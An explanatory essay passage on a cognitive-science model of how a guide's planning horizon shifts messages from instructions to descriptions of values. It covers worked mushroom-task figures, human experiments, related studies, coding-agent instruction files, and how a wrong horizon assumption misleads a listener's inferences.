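The patch from the earlier example shows how the best message changes with the horizon. It has a spotted red mushroom (+1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). Suppose the guide says only true things to the same literal listener as before. The table gives the average reward per patch for each of four messages, with the best at each horizon in bold. The figures are calculated from the published formula, and Sumers and colleagues do not report them.

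| Message | Present | Future | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is worth +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | **0.67** | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.48 | **0.64** | 0.72 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.63 | **0.79** |

The instruction yields 0.23 more than "spotted is worth +1" at this patch but 0.31 less at each later one, so "spotted is worth +1" becomes the better choice at about H = 1.7, before the tourist has one full extra patch to visit. "Green is worth +2" becomes better than "spotted is worth +1" at about H = 3. Around that point, "blue is worth −2" is very slightly better than either, because it keeps the tourist away from the worst mushroom here and is also useful elsewhere.

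At H = 4, the best message is about a colour that doesn't appear in the current patch. The tourist scores 1.67 points less now than with the instruction, but about 1.03 points more at each of the three later patches.

Sumers and colleagues plot an example in which the spotted red mushroom is also the one to take. As the horizon H lengthens, their simulated speaker moves from messages that single out that mushroom to describing blue, and then to describing green. This speaker can exaggerate, however, which makes instructions less useful by comparison. At the patch in the table, the false message "spotted is worth +2" overtakes the instruction at about H = 1.03. A guide who cares about telling the truth therefore has reason to keep giving instructions at slightly longer horizons than the simulated speaker does.

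### The switch across all 84 patches

Sumers and colleagues repeated the simulation for every patch at horizons from 1 to 10, with a speaker who almost always chose the best message (β = 10). In some runs the speaker could use only instructions, and in others only descriptions. Instructions were best at H = 1, but descriptions did better as the horizon grew, and a speaker who could use both eventually used only descriptions. In their shorter account of the model, they report that this speaker used only descriptions at every horizon above 2.

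The switch comes so early because a guide who always names the best mushroom in view helps the tourist much less at later patches. The tourist earns 1.75 on average now, but only about 0.44 at each later patch, because two patches in three don't have that mushroom. A guide who says "green is worth +2" every time, without looking at the patch, earns the tourist 1.28 on average everywhere. At H = 2 this second guide is already ahead, by 1.28 to 1.09 per patch.

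One sentence can teach a listener a lot because the simulated world is so small. Colour accounts for 80% of the variation in the mushrooms' values, so a listener who knows what green is worth already knows a good deal. In the 2021 simulations by Sumers and colleagues, a listener who had heard "green is worth +2" chose the best of three options 73% of the time.

A single description helps less when a task has more features. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, studied people booking flights with eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops. They calculated that a listener who knew the exact value of one randomly chosen feature would pick the best of three flights 43% of the time, against 33% by guessing. A speaker would describe a more important feature than a random one, so the comparison with the mushrooms is rough. Still, where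 many features matter about equally, instructions should remain more useful than descriptions for longer than they do in the mushroom task.

Sumers and colleagues also found that speakers who could only give instructions still favoured the present patch even at H = 10. Suppose the patch has a solid green mushroom (+2), a solid red one (0) and a solid blue one (−2). "Take the solid green one" earns 2 points now and an average of 0.5 in each later patch. "Take the spotted green one" earns an average of 0 now, because none is in view, and 0.75 in each later patch. The second instruction gains only 0.25 per later patch, so it would take eight of them to recover the 2 points. Such a guide may care a great deal about later patches and still have no good way to help with them. People's messages would look short-sighted for the same reason if they had no convenient way to describe what they value.

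Sumers and colleagues leave out the division by H in the shorter account. This doesn't change which message is best, but it affects how reliably a noisy speaker chooses it, because the softmax rule depends on how much better one message is than another. At H = 4 and β = 10, a speaker at the patch in the table prefers "green is worth +2" to "spotted is worth +1" by about 6 to 1 with the division, and by more than 1,100 to 1 without it.

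The version with the division therefore assumes that the guide takes equal care over every tourist, while the version without it assumes that the guide chooses more carefully when more patches depend on the message. The second seems to me at least as plausible an account of human effort, but it also makes the switch to descriptions look sharper.

### When there are more mushrooms to choose from

With only three mushrooms in view, a guide can often find a description that singles out the best one, so descriptions do nearly as well as instructions even at H = 1. Sumers and colleagues therefore varied the number of options and found that the simulated speaker used instructions more as patches grew, because an instruction can pick out the best mushroom in a patch of any size and a description often can't. With all nine mushrooms in view, "take the spotted green one" earns 3 points, while the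 best description, "green is worth +2", earns about 1.99 because the tourist can't tell the three green mushrooms apart.

Larger patches also help instructions for a reason more specific to the design of this world. There are only nine kinds of mushroom, so the tourist meets the same kind more often when patches are larger. A given mushroom appears in a third of patches of three, in five ninths of patches of five, and in every patch of nine. The future reward of "take the spotted green one", calculated from the formula, rises from 0.75 to 1.50 to 3.00. With seven or more options, this instruction beats every description, even for a guide with an unlimited horizon.

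This second effect is unlikely to carry over to most real choices. Someone who compares seven flights today will probably not see the same seven next month, so a longer list would make an instruction more valuable now without making it more useful later.

### A guide who considers all nine

In the last of the 2021 simulations, which came before the horizon formula, Sumers and colleagues had the informer, the best-action speaker and the reward speaker choose a description as if the listener faced all nine options at once. They then tested the listener on ordinary patches of three. The table compares the results with those of speakers who considered only the patch in view.

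| Speaker | True messages, patch in view | True messages, all nine | Reward over all patches, patch in view | Reward over all patches, all nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informer | 100% | 100% | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| Best-action | 33% | 44% | 0.486 | 0.748 |
| Reward | 36% | 53% | 0.522 | 0.949 |
| Best-action, no noise | 46% | 50% | 0.690 | 0.958 |
| Reward, no noise | 49% | 100% | 0.710 | 1.28 |

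The wider view improved both speakers that aim at the listener's choices, but helped the reward speaker more. The best-action speaker still tries only to get the listener to take the spotted green mushroom. Without noise, it is indifferent between "green is worth +2" and the false "spotted is worth +2", and its average of 0.958 is halfway between what the two messages earn. The reward speaker also considers the other eight mushrooms, and without noise it always says "green is worth +2".

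The rise in truthfulness depends partly on the permitted messages. Their scale stops at +2, and the most useful of them happens to be true. If the guide could say "green is worth +3", that message would earn very slightly more (1.29 against 1.28) because the listener would make fewer slips, and the noiseless reward speaker would no longer tell the truth. The wider view reliably favours a message about the features that matter most.

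These speakers considered one large choice rather than a series of small ones, so the simulation doesn't test the horizon itself. In the same paper, Sumers and colleagues suggested extending the work to a listener who acts on a single message in several different situations. The speaker would then have to aim for general usefulness, which had previously been only a side effect. The horizon formula implements that suggestion.

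### Weighing two aims or switching between them

Lin and colleagues combine the present and the future differently. In their model, the probability that a speaker with reward weights θ says u in situation M is:

p(u | θ, M) = α · p_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) · p_reward(u | θ)

The term p_action models a speaker who wants the listener to take the best option now, and p_reward models a speaker who describes what they value regardless of the present options. Lin and colleagues call α the speaker's "nearsightedness". α resembles 1/H, but it mixes two kinds of speaker, while the horizon formula describes a single speaker who adds up two kinds of reward.

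The difference shows at H = 2 in the mushroom example, where the best true message is "spotted is worth +1", a compromise that is best neither for this patch nor for later ones. A noiseless guide following the mixture with α at one half would say "take the spotted red one" half the time and "green is worth +2" the other half, and would never offer the compromise.

Lin and colleagues tested their model on messages from people. They paired online workers for a six-round game in which a user knew a set of flight preferences and an assistant had to book the best of three new flights each round. After the first round, the assistant could guess or ask for another message. Both players lost points for a wrong guess and earned more when the assistant chose correctly without asking, so the user had a reason to think beyond the first round. The 813 games produced 2,568 messages.

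Some users described one flight ("i like the flight that is $64"), some listed their preferences, and many did a bit of both ("one stop that is short"). A listener that assumed an even mixture of the two aims picked the best of three new flights 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% for one that assumed speakers only describe what they value and 52.8% for one that assumed they only pick out a flight.

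This is evidence that people's messages serve both aims, although the gain over the description-only assumption is small. It is weaker evidence that the horizon sets the balance, because Lin and colleagues kept α at one half in every round, while the horizon formula implies that users should become more nearsighted as the game nears its end. A hypothetical listener that always used whichever of the two simpler models did better in a given round reached 62.9%, so the balance seems to vary from message to message.

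### What would move the switch

The change is from instructions to descriptions as H grows because a good description is useful at more patches. The point at which it happens depends on assumptions that real conversations often break. The figures below are again calculated from the formula, for the patch with the spotted red mushroom.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that later patches are unrelated to the present one. People often return to the same shop or drive the same route. If a share q of later patches are exact copies of this one, the weight on the present patch becomes 1/H + (1 − 1/H) · q, which never falls below q. With a quarter of later patches the same, "green is worth +2" becomes the best true message after about ten patches instead of three. With a third the same, it never does. It becomes the best message sooner if the guide knows that the tourist is heading for a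 meadow full of green mushrooms.

If a guide doesn't know what the later patches are like, the present patch may be the best clue available. A guide who relies on it will act as though later patches resemble it, which also favours instructions.

Letting the guide send more than one message can remove the conflict. "Take the spotted red one, and remember that green ones are good" yields 1.00 at the current patch and 1.28 at each later one, provided the tourist understands that the command applies only to this patch. At H = 4, the average is 1.21 per patch, compared with 0.79 for the best single message. If the guide can instead send a new message at every patch, instructions remain best however long the trip lasts.

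A listener can also learn from repeated instructions. Lin and colleagues found that users tended to mention the same few striking features round after round, while the flights they asked for kept giving new information about all eight features. Speakers therefore have less reason to switch to descriptions when the listener learns from a series of commands.

The model also assumes that guide and tourist understand words the same way. This is more likely to hold for an instruction, since the guide can point at the mushroom. Suppose the tourist understands the instruction perfectly but grasps "green is worth +2" only half the time and otherwise picks at random. The description then overtakes the instruction at about H = 5.3, up from 2.6. Misunderstanding could instead favour the description if the tourist knows colours but not the names of mushrooms.

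A related assumption is that the literal listener makes random mistakes after a description but not after an instruction it can carry out. Sumers and colleagues say they kept the listener fairly noisy partly because descriptions would otherwise often be equivalent to instructions in such small patches. If the listener always took the mushroom it thought best, it would earn the full 1.00 at this patch after hearing "spotted is worth +1", and the instruction would stop being the best choice as soon as H rose above 1. With a noisier listener (β = 1), the instruction would stay best until about H = 3.4. The figure of 1.7 in the worked example therefore depends as much on how noisy the listener is assumed to be as on anything about guides and tourists.

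The guide in the model also knows the exact value of every feature. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) makes a similar assumption in modelling how people answer "why?" questions. Its speaker knows the actual causal situation and wants only to be useful to the listener. People who can't put a value on each feature will give poorer descriptions, and should keep using instructions at longer horizons.

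The effect of planning is harder to predict. In a task with many dependent steps, an instruction that names one step covers little, which favours descriptions. But an instruction can name a whole route or a goal, and a listener who knows what the speaker values may still plan badly. Sumers and colleagues note that a model of such tasks would need instructions at different levels of abstraction and descriptions of what each action leads to. They also point out that following instructions may be best when the value of an action depends on what came before it. For example, a guide who wants the tourist to bring home one mushroom of each colour can't express this as a fixed value for green, however many patches lie ahead.

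## Whether people change what they say with the horizon

A guide who follows the horizon formula usually gives a command to a tourist with one choice to make and describes features to a tourist with several. To see whether people do the same, Sumers and colleagues asked online participants to play the guide and varied how many patches each tourist would visit.

### Twenty-eight tourists

They recruited 119 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each participant learned what every colour and texture was worth and how tourists respond to messages, and then took a quiz on the values. Those who failed left early with $2, while the rest went on to the main task and earned $4.

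In the main task, each participant advised 28 tourists, one after another. The screen showed the tourist's itinerary and the three mushrooms in the current patch. Some tourists would visit only this patch, while others would go on to one or three more that the participant couldn't see, so H was 1, 2 or 4. Participants knew that they could accompany each tourist only to the patch in view.

To send a message, the participant clicked a button marked "Instruct Them" or "Teach Them" and completed the message from drop-down menus. The "Instruct" menu offered the nine instructions, and the "Teach" menu offered 16 descriptions instead of the 30 in the simulations. Sumers and colleagues wanted both kinds of message to take about the same effort to choose, so they removed the value 0 and the features "red" and "solid", which are worth nothing. That left green, blue, spotted and striped, each with a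 possible value of −2, −1, +1 or +2.

Colour might be more noticeable than texture, so the researchers varied which features had which values across participants, then converted all the answers back to the original scheme for the analysis. They also did not tell participants what the tourists picked, so that participants would rely on their own sense of what was helpful.

Each participant also completed eight attention checks, in which they had to describe spots or stripes and chose only the value, from −1 to +1. Sumers and colleagues excluded anyone who chose the true value fewer than seven times. After the quiz and these checks, 99 people remained, and their messages to the 28 regular tourists make up the 2,772 in the data.

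### A large change, then a small one

The participants mostly gave instructions at H = 1 and descriptions at H = 2 and H = 4. They sent 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions in all, with about a third of the messages at each horizon. Since at least half of the messages at H = 1 were instructions, these totals imply that instructions still made up between 14% and 40% of the messages at the longer horizons.

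Their messages also became more useful for later patches. A literal tourist who acted on them would have earned more at an average unseen patch when H was 2 or 4 than when it was 1.

Sumers and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which measures how far two sets of counts differ, to compare the messages at H = 1 with those at H = 2, and those at H = 2 with those at H = 4. The table also gives Cramér's V, calculated from their figures. It runs from 0, when two mixes of messages are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common.

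| Change in horizon | Chi-squared | p | Cramér's V | V expected from chance alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H = 1 to H = 2 | 336.1 | below .001 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| H = 2 to H = 4 | 40.3 | .04 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The change between one patch and two is far larger than chance alone would produce, but the change between two patches and four is barely larger. The test treats the messages as independent, although each person supplied 28 of them, so a p-value of .04 is weak evidence.

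The change between H = 2 and H = 4 may also have little to do with instructions. At the patch with the spotted red, striped red and solid blue mushrooms, the best true message is "spotted is worth +1" at H = 2 and "green is worth +2" at H = 4. Both are descriptions, but the test would not distinguish a switch between them from a switch away from instructions.

A small change at this point doesn't count against the horizon formula, because a speaker who follows it has mostly moved to descriptions by H = 2. But a cruder rule would fit the results about as well, in which a guide gives commands to tourists they will be with throughout and teaches anyone who will later be alone. A guide following this rule wouldn't need to count patches or estimate rewards.

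Larger patches could show whether guides use the crude rule or the formula. With seven mushrooms in view, including the spotted green one, "take the spotted green one" scores highest under the formula at every horizon, but a guide who used the crude rule would still teach at H = 4.

Some guides may have done more than follow the crude rule. About 43% of instructions named the spotted green mushroom, the best of the nine. It grows in only a third of the patches, so guides who named the best mushroom in view at every patch would have named it a third of the time. Guides must have given instructions more often when it was in view, or sometimes named it when it wasn't. Either habit would help tourists later, since no other instruction earns as much at unseen patches.

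### Truthful guides

Participants departed from the model most clearly by telling the truth. In the 2021 simulations by Sumers and colleagues, speakers who cared only about reward often exaggerated, and the 2022 model inherits this tendency. For example, take the patch with the spotted red mushroom at H = 1, and set β to 3, the value that Sumers and colleagues chose for modelling the participants. The formula then implies these probabilities:

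| Message | Probability in the model |
| --- | --- |
| "Take the spotted red one" | 38% |
| "Spotted is worth +2" (false) | 36% |
| "Spotted is worth +1" (true) | 19% |
| All other messages | 7% |

The modelled guide makes the false claim about spots nearly twice as often as the true one. Participants almost always chose true descriptions, although only four of the 16 options were true.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because green and blue already have the most extreme values available. Participants could exaggerate only about spots and stripes. They also had little reason to. Exaggeration helps in the model because it reduces the tourist's random slips. Participants read only that tourists would "choose or avoid mushrooms accordingly", and without feedback they couldn't discover that exaggeration helps.

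Sumers and colleagues excluded people who failed to choose true values in attention checks, but a guide willing to lie to increase the tourist's reward would have passed. The checks offered no value above +1, and the true value would lead the tourist to a good mushroom. However, the checks could have given participants the impression that their job was to state values correctly.

Sumers and colleagues found in later experiments that people trade truth off against usefulness, which is better evidence that people care about truth. The menu therefore probably doesn't fully explain why the mushroom guides were truthful, though the mushroom experiment can't show how much reward people would give up to avoid a false statement.

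### Differences between guides

Guides varied a good deal in how often they gave instructions. The appendix to the 2022 paper lists three who used only instructions, three who used only descriptions and 93 who used both, for a total of 99. The main text gives the number who used both as 96, which would be correct if only three guides, rather than six, had used a single kind of message.

Sumers and colleagues also plotted the choices of eight randomly chosen participants, whose overall preferences differed widely. Even so, the researchers report that virtually everyone used more descriptions as the horizon grew. A listener could therefore hear the same instruction from a guide who is thinking only of this patch or from one who habitually gives commands.

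### What the design could have produced by itself

The researchers showed participants every itinerary and told them to consider it. Someone who meets 28 tourists with different itineraries can easily guess that the researchers expect different messages. That guess alone could have produced the change between H = 1 and H = 2, even in people who rarely think about later choices unprompted.

Outside the experiment, speakers seldom get such a clear reminder of the horizon. A person who asks an AI system to book a flight, for example, isn't shown how many bookings are still to come. The experiment shows that people can take the horizon into account when someone points it out, but not how often they work it out for themselves. The comparison between horizons would also have been less obvious if each participant had met only tourists with the same number of patches to visit.

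The button labels could have had a similar effect. "Teach" suggests that the listener will use the information later. The page that introduced the buttons also explained that a tourist given an instruction picks at random if the named mushroom is missing, whereas teaching gives "general information", so participants knew the weakness of instructions before they met their first tourist. They could have matched "visits other patches alone" with "Teach" without considering the reward from any particular message.

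The labels are less likely to explain which mushroom or feature people named once they had clicked a button. Repeating the experiment with neutral labels would show how much of the change depends on the labels' wording.

The training on feature values could not have produced the change by itself, because participants had the same training at every horizon. But it could have raised the number of descriptions overall, because everyone who reached the main task had passed a quiz on the values and could look them up at any time. People who don't know such values might keep giving commands even to a listener who will act alone for months.

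It could also have encouraged truthful descriptions. Participants had just learned that spots were worth +1, so this was the obvious number to pick from the menu. A person with only a vague sense of what they value has no exact number to report and may unintentionally overstate how much they value something.

The menus didn't let guides combine a command with a description, as speakers normally can. Guides who wanted to do both had to pick one, which could make them appear to switch between commands and descriptions more sharply than they would in conversation. Removing the descriptions of red and solid also meant that a guide who picked a description carelessly would, on average, pick a better one.

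The lack of feedback makes the finding stronger in one respect, because the mushroom guides couldn't have learned by trial and error that descriptions work better on longer trips. They must have used the explanation they were given and their own judgement. Their pay also seems to have been the same whatever the tourists picked, so they adapted their messages without the incentive that the "Show" group had in the gridworld study, where people expected to earn more if their partner did well.

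### Feedback in people's own words

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) paired 208 people for a game in which one player, the learner, steered a robot and the other, the teacher, wrote freely in a chat. The robot collected coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Both players could see the shapes and colours, but only the teacher could see the points. Each pair played ten levels, each with a different set of objects. The learner had eight seconds to act, and the teacher could then send as many messages as they liked.

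The researchers trained a classifier to sort the messages from the resulting 1,040 rounds. The shares in the table overlap because teachers sometimes gave several kinds of feedback in one round.

| Kind of feedback | Example | Share of rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | 63% |
| Descriptive | "The light-blue squares are high valued" | 34% |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | 6% |

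Descriptions were more than five times as common as commands, which the horizon formula predicts. The teacher spoke after the learner had moved, so a message could help only at later levels. But Sumers and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. The learner could collect 124 combinations of objects at each level, and spelling out the best one would be harder than saying which colours and shapes were good.

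The mushroom guides couldn't give praise or criticism, the most common kind of feedback, because they spoke before the tourist chose.

Sumers and colleagues didn't vary the horizon on purpose, but the number of levels left fell from nine to none over the game. Teachers moved from descriptions towards evaluation as the game went on. The shrinking horizon could explain this, but so could the learners' improvement, since a good learner needs less explanation. On level 6, learners scored poorly and teachers moved back towards descriptions, even though fewer levels remained. Teachers therefore seem to have responded more to how the learner was doing than to how much of the game was left, though a single difficult level is weak evidence.

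### When speakers can't see the features

A speaker may also name a specific object because they have no general description to offer. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared teaching by chat with teaching by demonstration in a similar game, where each object was worth +1 or −1 depending on its colour, shape and fill. Chat conveyed complicated rules better. Teachers could write something like "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", while people who learned from demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one.

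In a second experiment, with 298 pairs, the researchers hid the colours, shapes and fills from some of the teachers, who could still see where the good and bad objects were. Teachers who could see the features mostly wrote about them, while the others referred to particular objects, as in "top left the top 2 are negative". Hiding the features made it much harder for learners to work out the rule from chat, but made little difference to what they learned from demonstrations.

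All of these teachers had ten levels to prepare for, so the difference in what they wrote came from what they could see, not from how far ahead the learner would act. A listener who took every specific message as a sign of a short horizon would misread the teachers who couldn't see the features. The mushroom experiment avoided this problem by making sure every guide knew the values.

Teachers in the chat condition may also have cared more about the learner's score than about whether the learner fully understood the rule. Sumers and colleagues suggest that some deliberately simplified the harder rules, teaching a version that was good enough to earn points. Simplifying would fit a speaker who cares about later rewards better than one who wants the listener to believe the exact truth.

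### Advice for the next player

In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) studied advice that people left for strangers. They arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten simple video games, with two lives per game, and then wrote a message for the next person in the chain. The text box already contained the message the writer had received, which they could edit, extend or delete. Writers knew that part of their bonus depended on how well the next player did.

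The 800 messages contained 3,994 sentences, which the researchers sorted with the help of the language model GPT-3. The system was 78.5% accurate on 200 sentences that people had labelled, so the share of each kind of sentence is approximate. Most sentences were either concrete advice about what to do or concrete facts about how the game worked, such as "yellow squares can be reverted". The two kinds were about equally common and predicted the next player's progress about equally well.

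Players who could write what they liked combined advice about actions with information about the world. They seldom had to choose between the two, because the median message grew from two sentences in the first generation to six in the eighth. This supports the suspicion that the menus made the mushroom guides' switch look sharper than it would be in ordinary speech. The comparison is loose, however, because facts about how a game works aren't the same as statements about how much a feature is worth, and most of the players' sentences mentioned neither winning nor losing.

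The messages also included abstract strategies, such as "avoid trapping yourself", and these tended to become more common over the generations. Such a sentence is a command that applies at every level of the game, whereas commands in the mushroom experiment were always narrower than descriptions. Ordinary language has general commands too. "Always take the green ones" would help a tourist at most patches, and the guide wouldn't need to give green a numerical value.

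Tessler and colleagues didn't vary the horizon. Every player started the same game from the beginning with two lives, and every writer had the same reason to help. The chains therefore show what people write for someone who will act alone for a while, but not whether they would write something different for someone with only one move to make.

*Language and Experience* (2025) reports a similar relay with artificial agents, which also had two lives before they wrote advice for the next agent. Over ten generations, performance improved in all the games the agents hadn't mastered at the start, although in two of them later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones. This shows that written advice can build up between machines, but the horizon again stayed the same and no person wrote the advice.

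### Standing instructions for coding agents

Software developers now often leave a text file of standing guidance with a project's code for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software. Many of these files are named AGENTS.md, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses CLAUDE.md, and the code editor Cursor has its own rule files. Developers can expect an agent to use the file many times, including on tasks nobody has thought of yet. On the horizon view, the file should therefore contain mostly information that is useful across many tasks.

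Much of the content fits this expectation. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of 2,303 such files from 1,925 projects, sorts their contents into 16 categories. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reports that the most common contents in that study were commands for building and testing the software, details of how it works, and its architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. Another study found sections on architecture in 72.6% of 328 Claude Code files. Research on Cursor rules has found a similar mixture. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) lists the main themes in those rules as coding conventions, development guidelines, project information, directives to the agent and examples.

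These categories sort the files by subject, and a subject can include both commands and descriptions. "Run the tests with this command before you finish" is a command, but it also describes how the project's tests work. So the figures don't measure how much of a file is command and how much description. A high share of commands also wouldn't show that developers were thinking only of the present task, because most standing commands are meant for every task they apply to.

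What developers write may also differ from what they care about most. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* reports on 7,310 rules collected from projects and a survey of 99 practitioners. The practitioners rated architectural constraints as highly important, yet most of the rules concerned low-level workflow and formatting. This is consistent with the finding that most Claude Code files have a section on architecture, since a file may contain one such section and dozens of small rules.

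Developers may write so many small rules because an agent might work out the architecture from the code but not how a team likes its files formatted. Small rules are also easier to put into words. In either case, an AI system that assumed people write most about what they value most would overestimate how much these developers care about formatting.

Developers also revise their guidance. *Agent READMEs* reports that between 59% and 67% of the files had changed in more than one commit, a saved set of edits to a project. A developer who expects to correct the file after the agent's next mistake has less need to prepare it for everything. The author may plan only as far as the next revision even if the file stays in use for years, so a file's lifespan is a poor measure of how far ahead its author planned.

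It is also unclear how well developers judge what an agent needs. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites a study from ETH Zurich in which context files tended to reduce agents' success on real Python tasks and raised running costs by more than 20%. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) gives a slightly more favourable account of work on AGENTS.md files, in which automatically generated files brought no improvement and files written by people brought marginal gains. The horizon model assumes that the speaker knows how useful each message will be to the listener. If developers often misjudge this, what they write depends on their guesses about the agent as well as on how far ahead they plan.

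None of this research on standing files varied the horizon. Comparing the files with one-off prompts would help, but any difference might arise because developers write standing files with more care and after seeing what the agent gets wrong. A cleaner test would have developers brief the same agent on the same project in their own words, with some expecting to supervise it through a single task and others expecting it to complete twenty tasks alone.

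## How a wrong horizon distorts what an AI infers

The mushroom guides knew how many patches each tourist would visit, but an AI system usually doesn't know how far ahead a speaker was planning. A wrong guess can mislead it about the speaker's values even when it understands every word. It reads general lessons into messages that concerned only the present choice if it assumes too long a horizon, and misses lessons the speaker wanted it to keep if it assumes too short a one.

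### Turning the speaker's rule round

A pragmatic tourist uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards from the guide's message, as Bob did from Alice's remark about the cookies. The calculation now also depends on the patch, s, and the guide's horizon, H:

L₁(w | s, u, H) ∝ S₁(u | w, s, H) · P(w)

The tourist then chooses mushrooms by their expected value under the new beliefs.

The tourist first needs a value for the horizon, H. Sumers and colleagues treat a listener who knows the true horizon as a theoretical ideal, since real listeners don't know it. The simplest substitute is to assume a value.

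This inference closely resembles *inverse reward design*, a method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. A person who writes an objective for a robot usually has a particular environment in mind, and the written objective may leave out things that matter elsewhere. With inverse reward design, the robot treats the written objective as evidence and infers which true objectives would have led the designer to write it for that environment.

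Suppose a designer writes an objective for a mushroom-picking robot that will work in a wood with no blue mushrooms, and never gives blue a value. If the robot takes the objective literally, it will treat blue mushrooms as worth 0 when it finds them elsewhere. If it uses inverse reward design, it will reason that the designer would have written the same objective whether blue mushrooms were delicious or deadly, so it will stay unsure of their value and can leave them alone.

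That caution depends on the robot believing that the designer was thinking only of this wood. If it instead believes that the designer was preparing it for every wood in the country, it can infer from the omission that blue is probably harmless, because a careful designer would have mentioned a deadly colour.

In the mushroom model, a message corresponds to the written objective in inverse reward design. Sumers and colleagues note in their shorter account that inverse reward design assumes the designer is optimising for a known environment, while their speaker may also be considering unknown later patches. That method is therefore closest to H = 1.

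### Two wrong guesses at one patch

The patch of spotted red (+1), striped red (−1) and solid blue (−2) mushrooms from the earlier examples illustrates both errors numerically. The figures below are calculated from the published formulas for a simplified case, and Sumers and colleagues don't report them.

Suppose the tourist already knows every value except green's, which is equally likely to be +2 or 0. The guide can say only "take the spotted red one", "spotted is worth +1" or "green is worth +2", and chooses among these with β = 3. As in the published model, the guide speaks as if to a literal tourist who knows none of the values. The table shows how useful each message is to a guide with H = 4 and how often the guide would choose it.

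| Message | Usefulness if green is +2 | Usefulness if green is 0 | Chance if green is +2 | Chance if green is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Take the spotted red one" | 0.44 | 0.06 | 18% | 41% |
| "Spotted is worth +1" | 0.62 | 0.12 | 30% | 48% |
| "Green is worth +2" | 0.79 | −0.35 | 52% | 12% |

Suppose the guide says "take the spotted red one". According to the table, a guide with H = 4 would say this 41% of the time if green were worthless and 18% of the time if it were valuable. A tourist who assumes H = 4 therefore gives "green is worthless" a probability of 41/(41 + 18), or about 69%. The tourist reasons that a guide preparing them for three more patches would probably have mentioned green if it mattered.

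If the guide was thinking only of this patch, the guide's silence about green is no evidence of green's value. Nothing green grows here, so a guide with H = 1 would choose among the three messages in the same way whatever green was worth. A tourist who assumes H = 1 correctly stays at 50%.

The other error appears when the guide says "green is worth +2". A tourist who assumes H = 4 expects this message 52% of the time if green is worth +2 and 12% of the time if it isn't, and so becomes 81% sure that it is. A tourist who assumes H = 1 again stays at 50%, learning nothing about green from a sentence that states its value. This tourist expects the message only about once in 225 times, because it doesn't help at the present patch, and can only explain it as a slip that is equally likely whether or not green is valuable.

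These beliefs affect what the tourist picks. Suppose a later patch offers a choice between a solid green mushroom and a spotted red one, and green really is worth +2. Before hearing anything, the tourist expects 1 point from either and picks at random. A tourist who mistakes a short-sighted instruction for a lesson takes the spotted red mushroom 76% of the time and loses a point each time. After hearing "green is worth +2", a tourist who assumes H = 4 takes the green one 87% of the time, while one who assumes H = 1 still picks at random.

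More messages make the first error worse. If a short-sighted guide gives the same instruction at three patches like this one, a tourist who assumes H = 4 each time becomes 92% sure that green is worthless. The message "Spotted is worth +1" also strengthens this belief, to 61% after one message. A guide with H = 1 would send almost no other messages here, so the tourist grows more confident in a false belief while the guide behaves normally. A tourist who wrongly assumes H = 1 doesn't develop this false confidence at a patch without green, but doesn't learn about green either, however often the guide describes it.

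A listener who assumes a short horizon can also form false beliefs at other patches. Suppose a patch has a striped green mushroom and a spotted red one, each worth +1, and the guide, thinking of later patches, says "green is worth +2". A tourist who assumes H = 1 takes this as advice about the present choice and concludes that the striped green mushroom is probably better.

The size of each error depends on the assumed horizon:

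| Assumed horizon | Belief that green is worthless, after the instruction | Belief that green is +2, after "green is worth +2" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| H = 2 | 56% | 78% |
| H = 4 | 69% | 81% |
| H = 10 | 81% | 78% |

In this example, H = 2 is a good compromise. The tourist learns nearly as much from the description as at H = 4 and reads much less into the instruction. The result depends on there being three possible messages and a patch with nothing green, so it doesn't show that H = 2 is a safe assumption in general.

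### If descriptions have to be true

The pragmatic listener in the model doesn't take descriptions as literally true, because it assumes that the speaker chooses messages for the reward they bring and may exaggerate. It can therefore hear "green is worth +2" and remain unsure whether it is. After "spotted is worth +1", for example, the listener in the simulations by Sumers and colleagues still assigns a substantial probability to spots being worth +2.

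A tourist who accepts every description as true becomes certain that green is worth +2 when told so, whatever horizon they assume. This removes the more striking of the two errors but makes the other slightly worse. A truthful guide who finds green worthless can't say "green is worth +2", so they give the instruction more often. After hearing the instruction, a tourist who expects a truthful guide and assumes H = 4 is 72% sure that green is worthless, up from 69% without that expectation.

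The participants in the mushroom experiment almost always told the truth, so a listener who expects truth would fit them better. But a listener who rules out falsehood cannot handle an occasional false statement. Sumers and colleagues ran into this problem when they combined literal descriptions with learning from experience, because a few participants had said false things such as "spotted is worth −1". They therefore assigned a tiny probability, instead of zero, to weights that contradicted a description.

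A listener can draw a wrong conclusion from what a speaker leaves out, even if everything the speaker says is true. For example, a truthful guide may not mention green because it doesn't matter today, and the tourist has to decide whether the omission means anything.

### When simulated horizons don't match

In their shorter workshop paper, Sumers and colleagues tested the first error across all 84 patches. Their simulated guides always had H = 1 and could use both instructions and descriptions. The pragmatic tourist assumed a horizon between 1 and 10. The researchers compared this tourist's average reward at unseen patches with that of a literal tourist who heard the same message.

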